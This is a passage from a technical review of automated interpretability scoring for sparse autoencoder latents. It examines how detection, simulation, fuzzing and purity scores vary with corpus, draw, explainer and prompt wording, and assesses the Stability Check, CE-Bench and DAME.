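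Apart from fuzzing, the scores are fairly stable when the researchers change the explainer or the wording of the description, but unstable when the passages change. For one Pythia latent, the explainer wrote almost the same description from all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The description can't explain that range, so van der Ben and colleagues attribute it to the passages used for scoring.

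Checking whether two descriptions mean the same thing is therefore no substitute for scoring them again. When the researchers compared descriptions using text embeddings, those from different draws were more alike than those from different explainers (average similarities of 0.89 and 0.85 on Pythia), but scores agreed far less across draws than across explainers.

The paraphrase result is weakened by the use of Gemini Flash both to reword the descriptions and to judge them, since it might work unusually well with its own rewordings. When GPT-4o mini did the rewording in a small follow-up, the ICC was 0.87 for detection and 0.80 for simulation, so using the same model for both steps doesn't seem to matter much for those two methods. For purity, the ICC fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

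Detection can have a low ICC even when its scores change little from draw to draw. On Pythia, detection scores in the draw experiment had a standard deviation of only about 0.056 across latents. With an ICC of 0.18, the part that changes from draw to draw has a standard deviation of $0.056\sqrt{1 - 0.18}$, or 0.05, which is equivalent to one label out of twenty. When latents all score close to 0.6, a different label on a single passage is enough to change their ranking, so the ICC is low.

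Many latents also have exactly the same detection score, so the choice of the top ten is partly arbitrary. The published lifts imply that about nine of the top ten Pythia latents stayed the same from one paraphrase to another, but the top tens for the two explainers had only about one latent in common, despite an ICC of 0.75.

Fuzzing did badly everywhere, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. Their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where chance is 0.5, while Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76 with their own version. Scores so close to chance hardly separate real descriptions from guesses, so they contain little signal that could be consistent. The poor result may therefore reflect this implementation more than fuzzing in general.

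The simulation results warrant similar caution. If the researchers used the prompt they printed, which asks for one number per text, each score is a correlation over perhaps twenty numbers instead of several hundred. When there is no true relationship, a correlation over twenty independent pairs has a standard error of about 0.23. Scoring simulation token by token could well give steadier results.

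### When a different text should change the score

Scores can differ across corpora for good reason. A latent for assembly language comments ought to score differently on Wikipedia and on code. Changing the corpus can also reveal more about a latent. One Pythia latent got a description about bacteria and infection on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79, so both descriptions seem to have caught part of a broader pattern.

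Van der Ben and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. They cite a top-ten lift of 0.68 for this pair on both models. In their table, however, 0.68 is the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia, and the average on Apertus is 0.97. The argument is reasonable, but these averages don't show how much scores disagreed between the Pile and C4 alone.

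The choice of text also determines which latents get a score. Of the sampled Pythia latents, 258 were active somewhere in the Pile passages but only 215 in the Wikipedia ones, and 190 were active in all four corpora. Requiring ten activating passages per latent would have removed about half of the Apertus latents.

Paulo and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They ran 10 million tokens from RedPajama, another large web collection, through SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. In the SAE with 131,000 latents, 30% of latents activated fewer than 200 times, compared with about 10% in the SAE with 16,000. When they used the Pile instead, the share in the wider SAE fell to 15%. The share of latents excluded by a minimum activation count therefore depends on both the SAE's width and the text.

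The latents that did get scores were about as easy to describe on either corpus, with a median detection score of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. The similar medians are consistent with the low ICCs for corpus, because individual latents' scores can rise and fall while the median stays about the same.

### The variance shares

For their claim about SAE design, van der Ben and colleagues split the variance in scores among the four settings and the design. Their table gives these percentages, again with Pythia first and Apertus second:

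| Source of variance | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Paraphrase | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

(The running text of the paper has somewhat different numbers, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws in simulation on Pythia. The conclusion is the same either way.)

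The four settings together account for more of the variance than design does in every column. But each column adds up to about 100% without lasting differences between latents, which the researchers' formula for the total includes. The percentages are therefore shares of the variance from these five sources, not of all the variance in scores.

The larger problem is that the shares compare two different kinds of variation. On Pythia, the average purity score varied by only 0.007 across the four corpora and by 0.020 across the three designs. Shares based on these averages would be larger for design, but corpus has 24% and design has 0%. The corpus share must therefore come mostly from changes in the scores of individual latents, which largely cancel out in the average. Design has no such changes to measure, because a latent in a Matryoshka SAE has no counterpart in a BatchTopK SAE. As a result,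 the evaluation settings will get the larger share almost regardless of how much the designs differ.

The estimate for design is also rough because it comes from three SAEs per language model, and the researchers warn that they did not run every combination of settings and designs. They also did not match the designs on L0. The reported sparsity of the ReLU SAE for Apertus implies about 4,100 active latents per token, roughly 25 times as many as in the other two.

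### From latents to averages

The relevant measure for a benchmark is how far a dictionary's average score moves when a setting changes. Van der Ben and colleagues report the averages, and the next table gives the gap between the highest and lowest average for each setting on Pythia.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.138 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.007 |
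| Draw | 0.646 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.321 |
| Explainer | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Paraphrase | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.032 |
| SAE design | 0.154 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

For detection, the method closest to SAEBench's, changing the explainer moved the average by 0.006 and rewording the descriptions moved it by 0.011. The three designs differed by 0.021, and only changing the corpus moved the average more. These results don't support the idea that the explainer or the wording outweighs the effect of the design. They also aren't firm evidence that the designs differ, since two averages of about 250 latents with this much spread differ by about 0.01 through sampling alone.

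A small share of the variance can be enough to rank dictionaries reliably. Suppose the scores of single latents have a standard deviation of 1 (in whatever units), and dictionary A is better than dictionary B by 0.1. If latents from the two are pooled in equal numbers, this gap makes up about 0.25% of the variance. With $n$ latents from each dictionary, the gap between the averages has a standard error of

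$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

That is 0.089 with 250 latents per dictionary and 0.045 with 1,000.

| Latents per dictionary | Standard error of the gap | True gap in standard errors | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.089 | 1.1 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 2.2 | 99% |

A difference between designs that is too small to show up in a breakdown of variance can still put them in the same order nearly every time, as long as the evaluation is fixed and the sample is large. With around 250 latents, as in this study, small differences are hard to detect.

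This is also why reseed noise and the ICC can both be low. In Chanin's repeated runs of SAEBench, the average score of 1,000 fixed latents had a standard deviation of 0.002 or 0.003. We would expect this if each latent's score varied independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09.

### Shifts that do not average out

Sampling more latents helps only if they move independently. In the draw experiment, the simulation and purity scores clearly did not:

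| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

With independent errors, an average over 239 Pythia latents should move by about 0.02 between draws. The simulation average moved by up to 0.65. The averages for the two language models also rose and fell together, though the models have different SAEs and different latents, so something tied to the draw number must be shifting all the scores at once. A likely candidate is a random seed that controls which texts go into the test, or their order. Averages are usually described as stable even where scores for single latents are not. This is true of detection and fuzzing, but the swings in simulation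 are much too large for it to be true there.

For a comparison between dictionaries, the important thing is whether a shift affects both equally. Write the score of dictionary $d$ under evaluation settings $p$ as

$$S_{dp} = D_d + P_p + I_{dp} + e_{dp}$$

$D_d$ is the dictionary's own level. $P_p$ is the shift that the settings give to every dictionary, $I_{dp}$ is any extra shift for this dictionary under these settings, and $e_{dp}$ is sampling error. If one group scores dictionaries A and B under the same settings, the gap is

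$$S_{Ap} - S_{Bp} = (D_A - D_B) + (I_{Ap} - I_{Bp}) + (e_{Ap} - e_{Bp})$$

The common shift $P_p$ cancels. If different groups score A under settings $p$ and B under settings $q$, the gap also includes $P_p - P_q$, and scoring more latents will not remove it.

Within the same draw, the simulation averages for Pythia and Apertus differ by at most 0.068, and Pythia is ahead in four of the five draws. The averages can differ by much more when they come from different draws. For example, Apertus in draw 2 scores 0.58 higher than Pythia in draw 4.

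An invented example shows what the term $I_{dp}$ can do:

| Explainer | Dictionary A | Dictionary B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.88 | −0.01 |

Switching from explainer 1 to explainer 2 lowers both scores by 0.05, so A stays ahead of B. Explainer 3 works slightly better for B, which puts B ahead. If one paper scores A with explainer 2 and another scores B with explainer 1, B appears to lead by 0.03, even though A scores higher with either explainer.

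Van der Ben and colleagues could not estimate $I_{dp}$, because they varied the settings on only one SAE per language model and compared designs under only one group of settings. Their results show that the explainer, the wording and the draw have a small effect on the detection average of a given SAE, but it is unknown whether that effect differs between designs.

Two scores for the same SAE suggest that the details of an evaluation can create a lead. In the comparison of designs on Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 on detection, against 0.619 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.618 for the ReLU SAE. The gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka, divided by the pooled standard deviation, is an effect size of about 0.7, well above the "small" that the researchers report for every pair on Apertus. But in the explainer experiment, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.617 with the same text, explainer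 and scorer, which would erase its lead over the other two.

Chance in the choice of latents can't explain a drop of 0.08. The number of activating passages may be the cause. Of the 244 BatchTopK latents active in the Pile sample, 114 had fewer than ten. The strongest passages seem to have been used both to write the description and to test it, although the paper calls the test passages held-out. A description of a single passage will usually fit that passage, so sparse latents could score higher than frequently active ones for reasons unrelated to meaning. This would favor the dictionaries with the most sparse latents.

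### Larger models, more examples and other prompts

Paulo and colleagues tested a wider range of settings on more than 500 latents, nearly always from the same wide SAE. Unlike van der Ben's group, they drew test passages from all activation levels. The table gives median scores before and after each change.

| Change | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.76 |
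| Explainer: Llama 3.1 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.76 to 0.75 |
| Scorer: Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| Scorer: Llama 3.1 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.76 |
| Passages shown to the explainer: 10 to 40 | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| Passages shown to the explainer: 40 to 60 | 0.74 to 0.73 | 0.76 to 0.75 |
| Strongest passages only, to all levels of activation | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.73 to 0.77 |
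| Activation values added to the prompt | 0.73 to 0.74 | 0.75 to 0.76 |
| Step-by-step reasoning added to the prompt | 0.74 to 0.73 | 0.76 to 0.76 |
| For comparison, SAE width: 16,000 to 131,000 latents | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.73 to 0.76 |

(The published medians for the 8B model are the same as explainer and as scorer, and the quartiles nearly so. The two experiments may share data.)

Replacing a small explainer with a large one raises the detection score by 0.04, as much as making the SAE eight times wider does. A paper that used the 8B model to explain a wide SAE would therefore report the same median as one that used the 70B model to explain a narrow SAE. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that skip transcoders outscored SAEs on Gemma 2 2B by about the same amount, but their comparison avoids this problem because they used the same explainer, scorer and passages for both.

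Beyond a certain quality, a better explainer adds little to the score. Descriptions from Claude, the 70B Llama and people scored about the same. The human descriptions, which covered 100 of the latents, had a median detection score of 0.74. Paulo and colleagues note that they had tuned their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. Simulation was more demanding. With the same descriptions, the median simulation score was 0.33 with Claude as the scorer, 0.29 with the 70B Llama and 0.26 with the 8B Llama.

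Small changes in the median can hide large changes in single latents, as happened when the selection of passages given to the explainer was varied. With only the strongest passages for one latent, the description was the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. With passages from all levels of activation, the description also included "buff", "buffs" and the name Buffy, and detection rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the broader selection lowered the score from 0.89, for a description about food and leftovers, to 0.54, for a vague one about words near prepositions and articles.

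The best examples to show the explainer also depend on the test. Descriptions based on the passages with the strongest activations were better at ruling out inactive passages but did worse on weak activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test containing only the strongest activations would miss this weakness. SAEBench's test set has few weak activations, so it probably penalises narrow descriptions less than theirs does.

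### The judge

For the purity score, a model rates passages from 0 to 2. Puri and colleagues compared five models with GPT-4o on nearly 290,000 ratings. The table shows what percentage of the time each model agreed with GPT-4o for each rating, and what share of its replies were usable.

| Judge | Rated 0 by GPT-4o | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 22 | 21 | 9 |
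| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 10 | 70 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 15 | 86 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compressed | 89 | 32 | 93 | 88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93 | 45 | 79 | 89 |

The larger models agree more with GPT-4o, whose ratings are used here as a reference but are not necessarily correct. The last two rows are the most useful for comparing papers. Puri and colleagues consider the 70B Llama and GPT-4o mini about equally good, but GPT-4o mini misses more of the clear examples, while Llama more often gives a nonzero rating to passages that GPT-4o rated 0.

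Switching judges can change the chance level of purity as well as the number of mistakes. The judges disagree most about the passages rated 1, which the method discards, so two judges will keep different passages. Since the chance level depends on the mixture of passages kept, the same latent can get two purity scores with different baselines.

An explainer trained to score well on one method can also do worse on another measure. Puri and colleagues compared descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B from their own pipeline with those from an explainer that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for high simulation scores. The descriptions from their pipeline, which had no such training, were slightly less effective for generating text that activates the neuron but had much higher purity. Van der Ben's group also cites Puri and colleagues for the finding that scores depend on the prompt's wording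 and on whether it includes worked examples.

### Has anyone re-ranked the dictionaries?

A direct test would score many SAEs with several explainers or prompts and compare the resulting rankings. No such study seems to have been published, though this is hard to confirm. The experiments above change the settings for one or two SAEs, or compare several SAEs under one group of settings.

Papers appear to disagree on one point, the effect of SAE width. Paulo and colleagues and SAEBench both found that wider SAEs score higher. Puri and colleagues, according to a literature review by van der Ben and colleagues, found that they score lower. These studies differ in scoring method, explainer and language model, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

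### The Stability Check and the checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check to run before reading anything into a difference in scores. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times while varying one setting, preferably the draw, since it takes the least effort and often causes the most instability. They then compute two figures:

| Figure | Threshold | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|
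| ICC | at least 0.5 | scores of single latents are unreliable |
| Lift of the top $k$ | at least 2 | the choice of top latents is close to random |

The researchers say that passing both is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the scores are valid. In their results, every scoring method fails the recommended version of the check. Fuzzing, which they consider the least reliable method overall, has the highest ICC across draws, at 0.35.

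For someone who wants to select latents, the check is useful and also suggests a remedy. If errors are independent between draws, the average of $m$ draws has an ICC of

$$\text{ICC}_m = \frac{m \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.18 for a single draw, so reaching 0.5 requires averaging 5 draws, and reaching 0.75 requires 14. On Apertus, where the single-draw ICC is 0.07, the same levels require 14 and 40 draws. Averaging more draws can't make simulation and purity scores reliable, because their ICCs across draws are zero or below.

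The check measures the wrong thing for ranking dictionaries. The invented dictionary with four latents fails it in runs 1 and 3 even though its average stays the same. A dictionary can also pass with an ICC of 0.9 and still lose its lead under a different explainer. A check for rankings would score all the competing SAEs under each of several settings and report how the gap between them changes. With detection alone, each latent needs one call to write its description and one to test it, so comparing two SAEs on 1,000 latents each with three explainers would take 12,000 calls. Van der Ben's whole study took about 46,000.

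The accompanying Minimum Reporting Checklist has five items:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws, with a note if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the lift

The five items leave out the scorer and the prompts. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, going from an 8B to a 70B scorer raised the median detection score by 0.04, as much as the same change of explainer did, so a paper could report all five items and still omit a choice that affects the score this much. To compare dictionaries, readers would also need to know the mixture of passages in the test and the minimum number of activations a latent needs to be scored.

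## Changing the scoring method

The ranking of SAEs can change with the scoring method, even if the text, explainer and scorer stay the same. The most direct evidence comes from van der Ben and colleagues, who scored a BatchTopK, a Matryoshka and a ReLU SAE on each of two language models. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka SAE has the lowest average score of the three by simulation and the highest by detection. On Apertus-8B, the BatchTopK SAE ranks last by simulation and first by detection.

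### The gaps between designs

Simulation scores vary far more from latent to latent than detection scores do, so a gap of 0.1 means different things on the two scales. To compare the gaps, van der Ben and colleagues use an effect size called Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A - 1)s_A^2 + (n_B - 1)s_B^2}{n_A + n_B - 2}}$$

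Here $\bar{x}$ is a dictionary's average score, $s$ the standard deviation across its latents and $n$ the number of latents. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

With simulation scoring on Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE averages 0.602 and the ReLU SAE averages 0.756, for a $d$ of −0.44. If the scores follow normal distributions, a random Matryoshka latent would outscore a random ReLU latent about 38% of the time. For the same pair, $d$ is −0.10 with purity scoring and 0.01 with fuzzing.

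These three values come from the paper. The others in the table are calculated from the paper's averages and standard deviations, assuming equal numbers of latents. The purity values for Apertus are approximate. A positive number means the first SAE in the pair scores higher.

| Language model | Pair | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka and ReLU | −0.44 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
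| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK and Matryoshka | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK and ReLU | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| Apertus-8B | Matryoshka and ReLU | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| Apertus-8B | BatchTopK and Matryoshka | −0.47 | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.3 |
| Apertus-8B | BatchTopK and ReLU | −0.36 | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0.5 |

With about 250 latents per SAE, the study's target, $d$ has a standard error of about 0.09, so values beyond roughly ±0.18 are hard to attribute to the choice of latents. On Pythia, BatchTopK scores higher than Matryoshka by simulation and lower by detection, and both gaps are just past that limit. On Apertus, the simulation and detection gaps between these two designs again have opposite signs, and both are far past the limit. Fuzzing doesn't separate any pair, which is unsurprising because its averages in this study are close to chance.

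However, the reversal on Apertus may have little to do with the SAEs' designs. As described above, BatchTopK's lead by detection disappears if its score is taken from the experiment on explainers. Its deficit by simulation almost disappears too, because its simulation score in that experiment was 0.672 instead of 0.508, compared with 0.675 for the Matryoshka SAE.

The number of activating passages per latent, already a possible cause of the change in detection, could explain both shifts. Suppose a test has ten inactive passages and only one active one. A scorer gets a perfect detection score if it finds the active passage and raises no false alarms, whereas with ten active passages it would have to find all ten. The simulation score would depend almost entirely on the one active passage. The correlation is close to 1 if the scorer gives a high number to that passage alone, but −0.1 if it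 gives the high number to an inactive passage instead. This would fit the wider spread of the simulation scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.436 in the comparison of designs and 0.225 in the experiment on explainers. Rarely active latents could therefore raise a dictionary's detection score while lowering its simulation score.

### Why the methods disagree

Each scoring method is sensitive to different faults. Detection is sensitive to the choice of passages, fuzzing to the exact tokens, simulation to the strength of the activation, and purity to strong activations outside the described concept.

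Suppose a latent activates on sums of money, and more strongly on larger sums. The explainer generates the explanation "prices and payments, especially small everyday ones", which has the right topic but is wrong about which sums activate the latent most strongly.

| Passage | Real activation | Scorer's yes or no | Scorer's predicted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| the merger was worth nine billion dollars | 9 | yes | 2 |
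| they sold the house for a million | 6 | yes | 3 |
| she got a forty-dollar parking fine | 2 | yes | 6 |
| coffee here costs two dollars | 1 | yes | 9 |
| four passages on other subjects | 0 each | no | 0 each |

All eight yes-or-no answers are correct, so the detection score is 1.0. Fuzzing would also give about 1.0, because the scorer would accept marks on the sums of money and reject marks on other words. So would purity, if the scorer accepts all four money passages as clear examples. But the simulation score, which is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, is only 0.15. If the description had been just "sums of money" and the scorer had predicted 8 for all four passages, the correlation would have been 0.70. The explainer's wrong remark about small payments therefore lowers the simulation score by 0.55 but doesn't change the detection score.

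The opposite can happen when the scorer is cautious. Suppose the scorer, given a better description, predicts strengths of 8, 5, 2 and 1 for the same four passages, from the merger to the coffee, but answers "yes" only for the merger. The simulation score is then very close to 1, and the detection score is 0.625.

Something similar may have happened in the experiment on explainers. With Gemini Flash's descriptions, the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia averaged 0.740 by simulation but 0.643 by detection. If there were no false alarms, a detection score of 0.643 means that the scorer recognised 29% of the activating passages. The detection prompt may have contributed to the low detection score. In it, the scorer is asked which texts possess the feature, but is then told to answer 1 if the sentence is "correctly labeled" and 0 if the tokens are "mislabeled". That wording belongs to fuzzing, since no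 tokens are labelled in detection.

The methods also differ in how much they reward detail. When van der Ben and colleagues limited descriptions to ten words, simulation scores on Apertus fell for both explainers, while fuzzing scores hardly changed. An explainer that writes long descriptions could therefore have an advantage under simulation but not under fuzzing.

### What a description of the text leaves out

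Intervention-based scoring changes a latent's activation and measures the effect on the language model's output. Its results can differ from those of all four methods, since none of them tests how a latent affects the output. Van der Ben and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. Scoring descriptions is practical for millions of latents. Interventions show an effect on behaviour but are not yet practical at that scale.

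Zhang and Wang give an example from a TopK SAE with 65,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M. One of its latents is active on "the", and another on possessive words such as "whose". In the text they examined, the first was active at 316 positions and the second at 57, with only 7 in common. Accurate descriptions of the two latents would be quite different, and a scorer could give both high marks.

They then added each latent's direction to the model's activations, with equal strength, at positions where both latents were naturally off. Both changes made the model more likely to produce the token "aim", raising its logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) by an average of 0.556 and 0.611. The logit rose on 15 of 18 prompts for one latent and 16 of 18 for the other. Across the model's whole output, the two effects had a cosine similarity of 0.943, where 1 would mean the same pattern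 of changes. By this test the latents are almost interchangeable. A single pair shows that such a mismatch exists but doesn't establish how common it is.

### Agreement across latents and across dictionaries

A comparison with human ratings can't settle how closely two automated methods agree. In the small sample that Paulo and colleagues had people rate, detection and simulation had rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60 with the human ratings. Two measures that both correlate with a third, at $r_1$ and $r_2$, can have any correlation with each other in the range

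$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}$$

These values range from −0.29 to 1. The two methods might have matched human judgments on the same latents or on different ones.

Two scoring methods can correlate highly across latents and still rank dictionaries differently, since one method can lower all the scores in one dictionary without changing the order of its latents. To find out whether a ranking holds, researchers need to score many dictionaries with both methods and correlate the dictionaries' average scores.

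### Scoring without a written description

All the methods in van der Ben's comparison rely on a description, so a low score may be due to a poor explainer or a poor latent. To address this problem, Paulo and Belrose adapted existing methods to work without descriptions in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). They compared the resulting scores with human evaluations on similar tasks and in several set-ups. They wanted a more direct measure that different groups could use in the same way.

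In an odd-one-out version of such a test, a language model is given four passages, three that activate the money latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the exception. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Because the test doesn't use a written description, the explainer's mistake about small payments can't lower the score, and a design can't gain an advantage because its latents happen to suit a particular explainer. But the result still depends on the model that answers the questions, and this version of the test doesn't measure whether the latent responds more strongly to larger sums.

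### CE-Bench and contrasting stories

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) removes the judge as well. It uses 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, chosen from the public database Wikidata and checked by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the stories, but scoring an SAE requires no language model other than the one under study, so the score is inexpensive and exactly repeatable.

In each pair, one story shows the subject in an extreme form and the other shows its opposite. For "computer", one story is about a machine that simulates the cosmos and designs molecules, and the other is about a dead device that can't add two numbers. The researchers run both stories through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over all the tokens of a story. Write $V_{1,i}$ and $V_{2,i}$ for latent $i$'s averages in the two stories. The contrastive score is the largest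 difference between them for any latent:

$$C = \max_i \lvert V_{1,i} - V_{2,i} \rvert$$

The independence score looks for a latent that reacts unusually to the subject. It compares the sum of the two averages with $\bar{I}_i$, the mean of that sum over all 5,000 pairs:

$$D = \max_i \lvert V_{1,i} + V_{2,i} - \bar{I}_i \rvert$$

The final score is $C + D - 0.25\,S$. Gulko and colleagues call $S$ sparsity, but it seems to increase with the number of active latents, so the last term penalises SAEs that use many latents at once.

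(They also rescale the differences to run from 0 to 1 before taking the maximum. If they did this separately for each story pair, the maximum would always be 1, so the rescaling must work in some other way. The paper's example for "computer" has raw values of 109 and 196.)

Because the score for each pair of stories takes the maximum over latents, a single latent determines it, and the others could be meaningless. Gulko and colleagues chose the maximum because only a few latents respond strongly to any subject, and an average would dilute their responses. But a latent that responds strongly to a pair of stories may still be hard to interpret, because it may respond just as strongly to unrelated subjects.

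Taking the maximum also favours wide SAEs. An SAE with 65,000 latents has sixteen times as many chances of a large difference as one with 4,000. If every latent's difference were an independent draw from the same distribution, the wide SAE would have the larger maximum 94% of the time. The finding that wider SAEs score higher is therefore weak evidence that their latents are better.

### How CE-Bench was matched to SAEBench

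To validate the benchmark, Gulko and colleagues compared its scores for 48 SAEs with SAEBench's interpretability scores. They counted how many of the 1,128 pairs of SAEs the two benchmarks ranked in the same order, and also calculated correlations.

| Version of the score | Pairs in the same order | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sparsity penalty | 70.1% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
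| Penalty with weight 1 | 75.5% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Penalty with weight 0.25 (final version) | 77.3% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Average over latents instead of the maximum | 70.9% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Count of outlying latents instead of the maximum | 56.3% | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The main result, a rank correlation of 0.71, does not independently support either benchmark, because the researchers tried several weights for the penalty and kept the one that agreed best with SAEBench on these same 48 SAEs. They also justified the maximum partly by its agreement with SAEBench on these SAEs.

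Fitting one weight to 48 scores can't explain the whole improvement, since a weight of 1 already gives 0.68. The penalty is a bigger problem because SAEBench scores are often higher at low L0, so subtracting almost anything that grows with L0 will bring another score closer to them. An obvious control would be to rank the 48 SAEs by L0 alone, without the stories. The published comparison doesn't include this, so it's unclear how much the stories contribute to the 0.71.

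The version without a penalty better shows what the stories contribute, although it also uses the maximum. If the 48 SAEs were independent, the 95% interval around its correlation of 0.55 would run from about 0.31 to 0.73. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because many of the SAEs share a design and differ only in sparsity.

The choice of SAEs also limits what the agreement shows about designs. The set includes 36 SAEs of six designs, all with 65,000 latents, and JumpReLU SAEs of three widths. Two benchmarks could agree well on such a set because both give higher scores to sparse and wide dictionaries, and still rank the designs differently at a given width and L0. Gulko and colleagues name TopK and P-anneal as the most interpretable designs on CE-Bench and say that this fits SAEBench's scores, but they don't report the agreement at matched L0. They left out Matryoshka SAEs for lack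 of SAEBench scores.

The researchers also ran CE-Bench on 45 further SAEs without published SAEBench scores, and found that the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B scored highest. They could have tested their formula better by scoring these SAEs with SAEBench too, and checking the fixed formula on SAEs they had not used to choose it. At SAEBench's usual nine minutes for a dictionary with 16,000 latents, scoring all 45 would have taken about seven hours on one graphics card. They recommend CE-Bench as a quick filter during development, with several metrics for the final evaluation, and the evidence is good enough for that use.

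### Latents that dominate the activations

Zhang and Wang argue that the root problem is the lack of an agreed goal. They propose that a dictionary should form an "atomic interpretable unit basis", a set of units that people can use to explain a model without breaking them down further. Ideally, units and concepts match one to one. They derive five criteria from this: no two units for the same concept, no missing concepts, no unit with several meanings, no dead units, and few active units on any input.

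Having several meanings is a property of one latent, and duplication is a property of a pair. To judge a whole dictionary, somebody has to decide how to combine these local results. Rather than weight every latent equally, Zhang and Wang group latents by dominance, which is a latent's share of the total activation on an input $x$:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{\lvert f_i(x) \rvert}{\sum_j \lvert f_j(x) \rvert}$$

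Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$. They average $\rho_i$ over many inputs, rank the latents by this average and divide them into four equal groups. They then score 20 latents from each group.

Their scoring method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), directly tests whether a description predicts how strongly a latent activates. The scorer receives the description and three passages, one each from the latent's high, middle and low activations, and ranks the passages by activation strength. A latent's score is the percentage of 20 such questions in which the whole order is correct, and random guessing gives about 17%. Mistral 7B, a small open model, writes the descriptions and does the scoring. DAME excludes the rarest latents, those active in fewer than 80 sequences.

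The money latent from the earlier example would fail this test. Its description gets a perfect detection score but would lead the scorer to rank the cup of coffee above the merger. Zhang and Wang checked for this weakness on 80 synthetic features, comparing a correct description of each with one that swapped high and middle activations but kept the latent active in the same places. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Predicting strength on a fixed scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no and fuzzing-style scoring did so for at most 22. The comparison favours DAME because DAME tests for this kind of error, but it confirms that the yes-or-no methods mostly miss such errors.

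### Do averages hide the worst latents?

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% on DAME and the rest averaged 64.1%. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs. The 2.3-point gap is less than half a question out of 20, so it is too small to be much use for judging any single latent. With this many SAEs, though, it is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p$ = 7 × 10⁻⁸).

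Dominant latents could score lower because they need longer descriptions than the 15-word limit allows, or because they are active more often. Zhang and Wang tested both possibilities by allowing longer descriptions on 28 SAEs and by comparing latents with similar frequencies. The gap remained on average. It also remained on a sample of six SAEs when they combined two explainers with two judges.

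A low score still doesn't prove that a latent has several meanings, because how strongly a latent with one clear meaning activates may depend on something the description omits. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the score tests how well a description predicts activations and doesn't count concepts. They have more direct evidence from 210 synthetic SAEs, where the concepts are known and no language model acts as judge. There, too, the dominant latents were less likely to be active within only one concept.

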